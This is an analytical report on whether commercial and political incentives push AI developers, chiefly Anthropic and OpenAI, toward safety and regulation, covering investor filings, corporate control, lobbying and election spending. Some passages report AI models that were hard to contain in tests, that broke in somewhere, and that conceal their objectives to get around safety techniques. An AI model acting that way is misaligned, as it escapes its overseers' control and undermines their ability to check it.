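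This could reduce sales if customers prefer agents that finish the job. But a company that gives an AI agent access to its files also wants to be able to stop it, so the code helps customers trust the product as well as reducing the risk of losing control of a model. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. So it's too early to say whether the company will keep to the code when a competitor's less obedient model gets more done.

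### Pressure from staff

Employees can see much that customers can't, such as whether a developer tested a model properly or ignored a warning. Skilled researchers are also scarce and can move to a competitor. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relationship with regulators.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls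 and that it slows down when needed.

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) gives broader evidence of employees' views than the two resignations, though the employees are anonymous. It reported in November that many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

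These are signs that staff may restrain a developer even when customers want its next model as soon as possible. So far, though, the companies have mostly responded with statements, and an employee who resigns can no longer object from inside. Staff who own shares also lose money if a delay lowers the company's value. Pressure from staff is probably weaker at some developers than at others. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use such agreements to prevent people from raising safety concerns.

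Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A developer that did this would give up sales but could still use the models to write code and build their successors, so it might fall behind its competitors much less than if it paused. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Customers could do little about the remaining risk, since they can't refuse to buy a model that isn't for sale, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage the risks of internal use.

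## What developers tell investors

In its S-1, Anthropic told investors that its reputation for safety may attract business customers, which supports the idea that safety helps sell AI. It also said that the regulation it advocates could slow its growth. This warning is evidence against the idea that Anthropic expects to profit from stricter rules, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem, because companies have good legal reasons to disclose many risks in an S-1.

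### How far to believe a prospectus

An S-1 carries more legal risk for a company than a speech or a sales brochure. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if the document contained an important false statement or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. However, the SEC doesn't vouch for the document, and Anthropic had to print on the cover that the agency had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus."

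The same liability leads companies to warn about almost everything, since shareholders who lose money have a weaker case if the company described the danger beforehand. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, noted that these warnings make up about 30% of the filing. Companies rarely say how likely a loss is or how large it would be. Anthropic warned that regulation could slow its growth, for example, but it could have written this whether it expected to lose 1% of sales or 30%.

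Statements about the past are more informative. Shareholders sued Facebook, now Meta, because its 2016 annual report described misuse of users' data by outsiders as a possibility, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. An appeals court let the case go ahead in 2023. Companies therefore have reason to admit what has already happened, and Anthropic did so in places.

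### Safety as a selling point and as a cost

Anthropic wrote that enterprises may be drawn to it by its "safety-focused positioning," and that a safety lapse could hurt it disproportionately. This fits Klein and Leffler's theory, in which a firm that earns extra profit from trust has more to lose when it breaks that trust. Most technology companies warn that an accident could damage their reputation, so Anthropic's claim that it could suffer more than others is more informative than the general warning. "Safety-focused positioning" could refer to trust in its products, safety from catastrophic risks, or both.

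The disproportionate damage hasn't shown up yet. Anthropic disclosed several break-ins by its models in the summer of 2026, and its share of Ramp's business customers still rose slightly. A worse accident, or one that exposed a customer's own files, might have a different effect.

Anthropic also warned, Nolan reported, that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. Buyers already can't check protection against catastrophe for themselves. If the seller can't check it reliably either, a reputation for safety depends more on how hard the seller tries than on how safe its product is.

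Anthropic also warned in the filing that its safety precautions may slow its capability gains. This matters a great deal because the company earns most of its revenue from models released in the past six months. Its caution may therefore attract some customers and lose others, and the company didn't estimate which effect is larger.

Anthropic's filing also warns that regulation could slow its growth. If the company expected new laws to bring it customers from less careful rivals, it would have had a reason to tell investors, but press accounts of the filing mention no such forecast. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic didn't expect to gain, because such a forecast would have supported David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture." Anthropic's lawyers would also have wanted the warning in the filing even if the company privately expected to gain.

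Anthropic told investors that its policy advocacy and public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement that similar rivals might escape, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also said that it expects to continue its advocacy.

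A company that cared only about profit would keep supporting regulation only if it expected to gain more than it lost from this backlash. Anthropic may expect that, or it may be willing to lose money for a cause it believes in, which its status as a public benefit corporation allows. These warnings don't show which is true, but they do show that supporting regulation has a cost for Anthropic beyond that of complying with the law, and the familiar argument leaves this cost out.

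Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic's managers seem to have believed that investors would value a reputation for caution but worry about the company actually being cautious.

### Who controls Anthropic

Ordinary shareholders have little power to punish Anthropic for spending too much on safety. The company has five classes of stock, described in its filing and in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

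| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | Up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
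| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The founders' single share decides the election of the other three and almost every other shareholder vote. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

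The founders keep this control even if they give away 98% of their shares. If most of them can't agree how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. Their control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. An investor who wanted to change the company's direction would then have to wait through several elections, and the Trust would still pick the majority of directors.

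Shareholders could also sue, but Delaware law gives the directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion. Directors meet their duty to balance profit against other interests if their decision is informed, free of personal conflicts and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. A decision to delay a model for safety would easily pass this test, and a decision to release it on schedule probably would too. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a member of the public harmed by the model could not sue on this ground.

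The critics' main point is that the structure protects managers who want to be careful but does not make them careful. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its promise. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, accepted that the filing identifies who can pause a release, but advised investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Chakravorti added that Anthropic's reports on its public benefit describe effort rather than results. He wants the company to publish a second document on the harm its products do to outsiders, because a prospectus covers that harm only where it might cost shareholders money.

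The Trust might supply the missing pressure, but outsiders can't tell how much. Before the offering, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the Trust isn't public. Four of the Trust's five seats are filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz called the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

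Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. But because the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, the committee that nominates directors doesn't have to be independent. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee.

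Investors without votes can also influence managers. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal incentive to raise the share price, though a higher price would also mean more money for the causes they support. Employees who own shares lose wealth when the price falls. And a company that expects to sell more shares later needs buyers to like its plans.

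### The bill for computing power

Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. It had signed purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, by the time of its amended filing on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

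If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over those 12 months, slightly less than these bills alone, so it has to keep growing or spend its reserves. Its customers, meanwhile, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

The danger isn't immediate. Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion before the offering, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that it raised another $26 billion privately alongside the public sale. Together with the proceeds of the public sale, that money could pay roughly half of what Anthropic owes by the end of 2030, even if the company earned nothing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) also found that $213.8 billion of the total, as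 it stood a week earlier, was conditional or came with a right to terminate.

Still, fixed bills make caution more expensive. At the coming year's average rate, Anthropic would owe about $12 billion during a two-month delay like the one before Fable 5, with only its older models to earn the money. The computers could still serve existing customers or run safety tests. But a year's delay, which the 2023 promise to pause might have required, would now be hard to explain to anyone who had lent money or bought shares expecting growth.

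The commitments also affect which laws would benefit Anthropic financially. A limit on the pace of development might leave its market share unchanged, but the market would grow more slowly while Anthropic's bills stayed the same. This makes Amodei's support for such limits harder to explain as profit-seeking.

There is also a commercial argument against supporting stricter regulation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centers on having its models improve their successors, and the company told investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. A limit on all developers would at least keep a rival from succeeding first. The ability investors are paying for is also one that Anthropic's own safety policy treats as dangerous. Rijo reported a warning, added on 2 November, that the company "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress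 due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules.

Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. If its leaders think that AI will go better with a careful company in front, they can see signing huge contracts to stay in front as a safety measure. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that neither commercial nor political pressure would decide how fast the company develops AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026).

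### What analysts think safety is worth

Stock analysts generally treated safety as a secondary asset. Patrick Walravens of Citizens Bank named three strengths of Anthropic, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026): all seven founders still work there, its market is enormous, and it builds safety into its models and can run them on four kinds of chip. He also listed unexpected model behavior among the main risks. He expected revenue to grow from $52.5 billion in 2026 to $137 billion in 2027, which leaves little room for a long pause.

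Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, similarly counted safety training among the intangible assets that protect Anthropic from competitors, along with research skill and the use of AI to develop new models (*Chasing New Frontiers*, 2026). But he did not include safety among his three reasons why Anthropic would win more business customers: most companies are only starting to adopt AI, they will pay extra for the most capable models, and Anthropic is building specialized products such as Claude Code.

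In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treated safety mainly as a source of risk for Anthropic, describing rogue models as an operational risk that grows as AI agents get access to real systems. A failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower releases or damage to enterprise trust. Tighter regulation is on that list as a harm to investors, with no suggestion that it might hurt Anthropic's rivals more.

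When Anthropic first filed confidentially for its IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the company's legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit could also cause some investors to pay less for the stock. The offering still raised a record sum, but that doesn't show what the company would have been worth with an ordinary charter.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a framework for AI regulation and said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model until January. Anthropic's shares closed above $100 for the first time that day, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), and reached about $110 the next. The rise is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay or the regulation to be very costly, because they were also waiting for a cybersecurity announcement, several banks had just recommended the shares,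 and an essay by a chief executive does little to make a law more likely.

Ygal Arounian, an analyst at Wedbush, expected no material effect on revenue because investors already assume that Anthropic will sometimes delay a model briefly. He wrote that this could change if the delays grew longer. Anthropic's record of caution has therefore made investors somewhat more patient, at least with delays of weeks or a few months.

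### The limits of insurance

Insurers could reward safety where customers don't, by charging careless developers more. They did something similar for nuclear operators, lowering premiums when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded their plants well. But insurers may be unable to offer this incentive for the worst AI accidents, if Anthropic is right that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover them.

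Insurers have also been wary of much smaller losses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from the policies they sell to companies. An insurer that excludes AI altogether treats all developers alike, however careful they are.

Without insurance, a developer can pay for a disaster only out of its own assets. Anthropic is worth more than a trillion dollars, which gives its owners a stronger reason to avoid disaster than they had when it was a startup. But the problem that Askell and colleagues described remains for any loss larger than the company's value. A law requiring developers to carry more insurance might not help much either, if nobody will sell it.

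### OpenAI and the companies already on the stock market

OpenAI is still private, so it hasn't had to make comparable public statements. Its executives expect to pursue a listing as soon as 2027. The company has also had more trouble raising money lately. MarketWatch, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had cut the sum it was seeking from $30 billion to $20 billion, and that Anthropic's lower-than-expected valuation had added to the pressure. Investors were concerned about OpenAI's own valuation and its ability to raise cash, and there is no sign that safety played a part.

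On paper, OpenAI's structure holds its directors to stricter safety obligations than Anthropic's does. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation, which owned about 26% of the shares and could appoint and remove the directors. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions, including that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. A safety committee at the nonprofit also kept the power to stop a release.

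Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to weigh safety against profit. Even a strict rule depends on the people who apply it, and OpenAI's mission, to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, is broad enough to justify either releasing a model or withholding it. If OpenAI lists its shares, its prospectus should show more clearly whether these terms are still in force and how the company describes their cost to investors.

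Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have warned shareholders about AI for years. Microsoft said in its 2018 annual report that flawed algorithms or biased data could harm its reputation, and Alphabet said in its report for that year that AI could raise ethical and legal problems that reduce demand for its products. Meta raised similar concerns in its report for 2023, including harmful content, bias and privacy. These warnings mostly concern product trust and the brand. General warnings about AI's effect on a company's reputation are routine, so they are weak evidence of whether that company uses safety as a selling point.

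Meta is a useful test of the idea that founders need protection from shareholders to be careful. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of its votes, so he can spend as much on safety as he likes and other shareholders can't remove him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet. Yet the Future of Life Institute graded both companies below Anthropic and OpenAI on existential safety, and no founder has that kind of control at OpenAI.

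## Positions on bills and political spending

When lawmakers proposed specific rules, most developers tried to weaken or stop them. Anthropic supported more of them than its competitors, but usually after asking for changes. In 2024 it opposed letting a state punish a developer before any harm had occurred. Neither a developer's existing safety practice nor its dependence on business customers predicts its positions well. In the 2026 elections, two rival political networks, one linked to Anthropic and the other to OpenAI's president, spent heavily on congressional races and gained little from it.

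### California's SB 1047

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill did not create a license, but it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as a weapons attack with mass casualties.

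Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended" and argued that testing before release and state oversight would burden developers and split regulation between states. Meta registered "concerns" and lobbied against the bill, calling the required risk assessments too broad. OpenAI opposed the bill and said it could drive advanced research abroad and so harm national security. The Future of Life Institute collected these reasons.

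Anthropic registered a "support if amended" position on California's SB 1047. It objected to a proposed new state agency and to letting the state act against a developer before any harm had occurred, preferring to make companies liable if poor precautions led to a catastrophe. Legislators softened the bill by making many of the changes Anthropic wanted. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," but added that Anthropic wasn't certain of this, and the company never formally endorsed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

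Elon Musk gave the clearest endorsement, saying he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. His company xAI was about a year old, had published no safety framework and had hardly any business customers, so a commercial reputation for safety can't explain his support. xAI was behind OpenAI, and a law that slowed the leaders might have helped it catch up, though there is no evidence that this was Musk's reason.

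### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Newsom signed California's next attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers, but it leaves out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on dangerous releases.

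Anthropic supported SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI opposed the bill while it was pending, and wanted California to treat companies that followed European or federal arrangements as compliant. After the vote, Meta called the bill a step in the right direction with room for improvement. OpenAI came to support state disclosure laws later than Anthropic did, when opposing California's would have achieved nothing.

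New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, and the version that passed the legislature in June 2025 still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Trade groups that represent Google, Meta and Microsoft asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. According to the Future of Life Institute, two of them warned that it might conflict with federal policy and hold back innovation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, also called the bill too broad and said it could hurt smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that he had written it so that it wouldn't apply to them.

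Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law. The revised act no longer bans dangerous releases, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, sooner than California does. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the revised act. In both states, the two developers agreed to a law only after legislators had removed the part that could stop a release.

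### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to assess dangers such as weapons misuse and loss of control, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

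Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed all of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest, especially the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing is weaker evidence of support for stricter regulation than backing a bill, because the act binds developers whether or not they sign, and the code may be the easiest way to comply.

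Several of the companies that signed had worked to weaken the act itself. Google argued in 2022 and 2023 that the act's obligations should apply further down the value chain, to companies that adapt a model for a particular use. OpenAI argued that models such as GPT-4 should face strict duties only if someone had adapted them in this way, and pushed to limit developers' liability. Meta wanted exemptions for open-source models, and Microsoft lobbied against the same part of the act. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of Anthropic's or xAI's position.

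The model by Laufer and colleagues predicts this preference, and in that model such a rule can make the finished product less safe.

### Federal preemption

Federal preemption is the use of a federal law or order to stop states from making their own rules on a subject. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Google, Meta and OpenAI favored preemption, arguing that conflicting state rules would slow them down. Lobbyists for Microsoft also supported the freeze.

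Anthropic lobbied against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards. Anthropic's position is hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Complying with many different state laws is largely a fixed cost, and in 2025 Anthropic had far smaller sales than Google to spread it over.

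Anthropic's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws makes more sense as bargaining, since developers have less reason to accept a strict federal law once Congress has blocked state laws. Public First Action, an advocacy group that Anthropic funds, objects to preemption only "without a strong federal standard," according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

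In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

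Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a plan to legally require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, developers could challenge the decision in court, and the law would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to face difficulties but still considered it the AI bill most likely to pass that year.

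In October, an AI bill from Anthropic leaked. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the criticism put the company on the defensive. Companies often draft bills for legislators, but when a developer writes the law meant to restrain it, it is easy to suspect self-interest.

### Do developers support what they already do?

The developers' records give some support to the theory that a company prefers standards close to its current practice. A dash means no clear public position.

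| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | EU code (2025) | Preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favorable | Supported | Criticized, then supported the amended version | Signed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed while pending | Supported the amended version | Signed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | – | Trade groups opposed | Signed | Supported |
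| Microsoft | – | – | Trade group opposed | Signed | Lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed | Mildly favorable after passage | Trade groups opposed | Refused | Supported |
| xAI | Musk supported | – | – | Signed one chapter | – |

The duties with the most support required the least change. All six developers had published some kind of safety framework by the time SB 53 became law, so its main requirement turned an existing practice into a legal obligation. The deadlines for reporting incidents were a bigger change, because developers had previously disclosed incidents when they chose to. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which went well beyond the occasional outside tests that some developers allowed.

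But developers with similar practices took different positions. OpenAI had published a framework in 2023 and still opposed SB 53 two years later. Google DeepMind's framework was more than a year old when trade groups representing Google fought the RAISE Act. Developers may need to be close to meeting a standard before they will support it, but being close is clearly not enough.

SB 1047 is the most informative case because its ban on dangerous releases resembled promises that developers had already made. In 2024 Anthropic's policy was to delay a model that was too dangerous for its safeguards, and OpenAI had promised not to release a model whose risk stayed "high." If they meant to keep those promises, the ban should have changed little for them. Yet OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic wanted to limit what the state could do before a disaster.

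The two companies may have wanted to stay free to break their promises, which both later weakened. Or they may have trusted themselves, but not a state attorney general or a new agency, to judge a risk. In either case, a voluntary promise is poor evidence that a company would welcome a law with the same content. A company may object to losing the final decision rather than to the cost of the safeguards.

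By July 2026 Anthropic had moved toward supporting stricter regulation while loosening its own policy. In announcing a donation, Anthropic (2026) called transparency alone "insufficient" and repeated its call for penalties and a government power to block dangerous releases. It had dropped its own promise to pause five months earlier. The request goes beyond writing Anthropic's current practice into law, and it fits a developer that finds caution too expensive unless its competitors are bound as well.

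### Does reliance on business customers predict a position?

If selling to businesses made a company favor regulation, Microsoft should be more supportive of it than Google, and Google, which has a large cloud business, should be more supportive than Meta.

Microsoft and Google signed the European code and Meta did not, which partly fits this prediction, but little other evidence does. All three companies pushed for federal preemption, lobbied against the EU's rules for general-purpose models and belonged to a trade group that opposed the RAISE Act. Amazon, which sells cloud services to businesses and owns part of Anthropic, also lobbied for preemption.

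Meta's release of free models explains its position on the code better than its lack of business customers does. Once others have copied a model, Meta can't take it back or monitor how they use it, so rules about misuse and incidents are harder for Meta to meet. That difficulty would also explain why Meta asked the EU for an open-source exemption. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, mostly keep control of the models they sell.

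OpenAI became more favorable to regulation before its business revenue overtook its consumer revenue in August 2026. It accepted New York's amended law in December 2025 and published its blueprint for audits and federal evaluations in June 2026, though by then it was already trying to win more business customers. The spread of state laws had also made some regulation hard to avoid, which gave OpenAI a reason to shape a federal law regardless of who its customers were.

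Six companies are too few to measure a correlation. Of the six, Anthropic is the most dependent on business customers and the most favorable to regulation. The idea looks convincing when comparing only Anthropic and Meta, but much weaker when Microsoft is included.

### The rival political committees

Developers and their investors also spent money to influence who would be elected to write the next law. Most of it went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

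| Network | Main known funders | Aim | Money raised or committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light national rules that override state laws | More than $140 million by April 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic, plus donors who are mostly undisclosed | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without them | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
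| Meta's committees | Meta | Defeat burdensome state AI bills and elect friendly candidates | $110 million in three committees, plus a California committee |

The Leading the Future figure comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the Public First figure from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and the Meta figure from Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The first two are the groups' own totals, and public filings showed less. In July, the newsletter Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in politics, counted $75.8 million raised by Leading the Future's three super PACs. Some of the gap may be pledges or money held by an affiliated nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors.

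Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency companies. The group has a committee for each party, so it can support friendly candidates in both and attack those who want stricter oversight. Public First also has a committee for each party. About three quarters of its spending had gone to support Democrats by July, according to Citation Needed.

Anthropic's contribution is harder to classify than the others. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First committees, and it gave another $20 million in July. It said that neither gift could be used to influence an election, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first as money for a group that backs candidates. The restriction may matter less than it seems,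 because if Anthropic pays for a group's public education, the group can spend more of its other donations on elections. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei also gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

Anthropic, which Citation Needed calls the network's chief funder, had given only a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action reported in June. Its second gift would have raised that share to at most about 40%. The network probably reflects the views of other people who worry about AI as well as Anthropic's interests. Outsiders can't tell how much it reflects each, because most of the other donors are unknown.

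OpenAI's position is also divided. Brockman personally gave to Leading the Future while OpenAI was calling for audits and mandatory federal evaluations. The network his money supported then attacked one of the authors of the New York law that OpenAI had accepted. A company's published proposals therefore don't fully show what the people who run it want from Congress.

### What the money bought

By the end of June, the two largest AI committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates (CNBC, 2026). The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where the candidates included Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million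 for him. Sledge reported a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was still more than 40% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a legislator who helped write the law without electing an opponent of regulation. It may have mainly wanted to warn other legislators against writing such laws. Crypto companies had used Fairshake to punish opponents in 2024, and the threat works even if the winner has similar views.

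Both networks then spent less. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance experts told him the industry had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A committee that backs candidates who are certain to win can later advertise a high success rate, but that rate is weak evidence of its influence.

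Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate seat than on any other competitive race in November. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million to help the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan, or nearly $4.1 million according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline."

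Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. But it also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who lost in November. In North Carolina, a separate group that wants stronger AI regulation spent $612,000 against a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, and she lost.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Meta's committees seem to have spent little of their money, at least early on. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, counted $1.9 million in spending by June.

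The 2026 midterm results don't show that voters want laws on frontier AI. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so most Republicans in close races would have struggled no matter who paid for their advertisements. Voters were also angrier about data centers than about weapons misuse or loss of control. A legislator might conclude that it is safe to oppose AI companies, including the one that asks for regulation.

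Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic," in an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026). The companies' policy differences would divide their donations in the same way, so the pattern of donations doesn't show whether commerce or conviction came first. The amounts also reveal little, because Anthropic's $40 million was about five hours of its third-quarter revenue, which it could easily afford whether it expected a small commercial gain or none.

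### Studies of industry influence

David Sacks's accusation of "regulatory capture" uses a term that has a more exact meaning in research. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a law that benefits Anthropic isn't capture if it also serves the public, and neither is a bad law that no company influenced.

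Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. The experts worked in government, universities and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most worried that companies would obtain weak regulation or none at all. This is the reverse of the classic theory, in which established companies want strict rules to keep newcomers out. The experts mentioned exemptions for particular companies and efforts to shift duties from developers to the businesses that use their models, as Google and OpenAI had tried to do in Europe.

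Agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of 17 interviews, more often than any other channel of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and managing the information that officials receive in nine. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes an example that would fit the last channel. An industry-funded trip took a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

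Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy had already been captured. The study reports their informed opinions rather than measuring influence, and it predates the fights over SB 1047 and preemption. Those fights mostly support the experts' main worry, because companies put far more effort into weakening or blocking rules than into making them stricter.

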